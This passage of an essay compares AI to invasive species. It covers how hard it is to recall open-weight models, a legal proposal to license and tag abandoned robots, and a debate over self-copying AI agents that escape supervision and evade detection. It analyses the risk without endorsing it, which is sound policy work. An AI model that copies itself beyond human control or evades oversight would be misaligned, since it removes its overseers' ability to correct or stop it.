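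Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the chairs' warning that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the chairs base that warning on what happened with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called the equipment a threat in 2012, but phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs write that replacing AI models "can take months of work", and that tracing adapted copies is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

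The two estimates could both be right, because they describe different jobs. One company might need months to replace a model in its own products and check that everything still works. Finding and replacing every adapted copy across the economy could take years. Neither estimate comes from timing an actual removal. The chairs were also arguing for American alternatives to Chinese models, so they had a reason to stress the risks of delay.

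Replacing a model in every American product would not recall it, because copies would remain on private computers and in other countries. In that sense, downloaded weights are even harder to eliminate than toads, because they can sit on a disk for years without upkeep and a single surviving copy can be duplicated a million times.

A few surviving toads can restart an invasion on their own, but a stored copy of an AI model does nothing until somebody runs it. People also tend to abandon old models when better ones appear, so an unwanted model may become rare without anyone deleting copies of it. A rare model can still be dangerous if it is useful to criminals, who need only one copy and may prefer an old model without safeguards to a new one with them.

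### Abandoned robots and Burmese pythons

*Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison between AI and a single invasive animal. It compares the Burmese pythons of the Everglades with robots, vehicles and other AI-controlled objects that keep operating after their owners abandon them. It also cites two earlier articles, by Sean McDonald (2024) and P. A. Martin Börjesson (2025), that call AI an invasive species. Kerri Lynn Stone is a law professor in Florida, and Joshua Stone is a lawyer whose clients include an AI security company.

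Pet owners and breeders probably released Florida's first pythons, but nobody knows who they were, so they can't be made to pay for the damage. Stone and Stone expect the same difficulty with an abandoned robot whose owner is untraceable or bankrupt. They suggest borrowing from Florida's rules on exotic animals by licensing people who develop, produce or own high-risk AI and tagging each machine. They also consider kill switches, criminal penalties for releasing a machine without control, and bounties for catching one.

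The comparison works well for legal responsibility but less well for spread. The pythons became a disaster because they bred. A thousand abandoned delivery robots would not multiply, and most would presumably stop when their batteries ran down. Stone and Stone say robots are worse in one respect, because some may never die of natural causes. They also suggest that robots could eventually build and modify other robots, but this is speculative.

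The proposed tags would also be harder to apply to software. An inspector can read a serial number on a robot, but someone who downloads a model can rename it and build it into another product. The pythons came from private owners rather than an official programme, so they are a better precedent for careless disposal than for a failed test.

### Owners, logs and patches

A sceptic could object that most AI agents are nothing like toads, because people designed them for a purpose and they have owners, leave records of what they do and can be repaired. This is largely right for a hosted agent, whose provider can see who is using it, read what it did and correct a fault for every customer overnight. Queensland's entomologists could do none of this once they had released the toads.

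These advantages shrink when the model runs on somebody else's computer. The model may still have an owner, but the owner might be the one misusing it. Any records stay on that computer, and a repair helps only if the owner installs it. Design also offers less protection than it might seem to, because developers do not choose every behaviour that training produces.

Boudry accepts that self-copying agents would be very hard to eliminate once loose. *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, had already argued that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without supervision could gravely endanger human societies. But he doubts that such agents would end the world, and considers computer viruses the closest precedent. Some viruses can alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have kept up with them for decades without a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely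 wipe out their hosts, and he expects obedient AI systems to help find and eliminate the uncontrolled ones.

This is a reasonable argument against expecting extinction, but a much weaker one against expecting serious harm. Toads have caused many populations of yellow-spotted monitors in Australia to collapse, though they have not eliminated the species there. Computer viruses are also an imperfect precedent, because people have to write them, while a capable agent might find new weaknesses by itself.

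Müller and colleagues think the stakes justify acting before the evidence is complete, and they appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for delays to nuclear power and to genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness. Yet both sides would ban the release of self-copying agents, so they disagree mostly about how near the danger is.

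The two proposals may differ more over open weights. Müller and colleagues want the copying of AI systems to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete", which would probably prevent developers from publishing model weights. A ban on self-copying agents would still let developers publish the weights of other models. The choice is difficult because somebody might later turn a model that cannot copy itself into an agent that can, and its developer could not then take the weights back.
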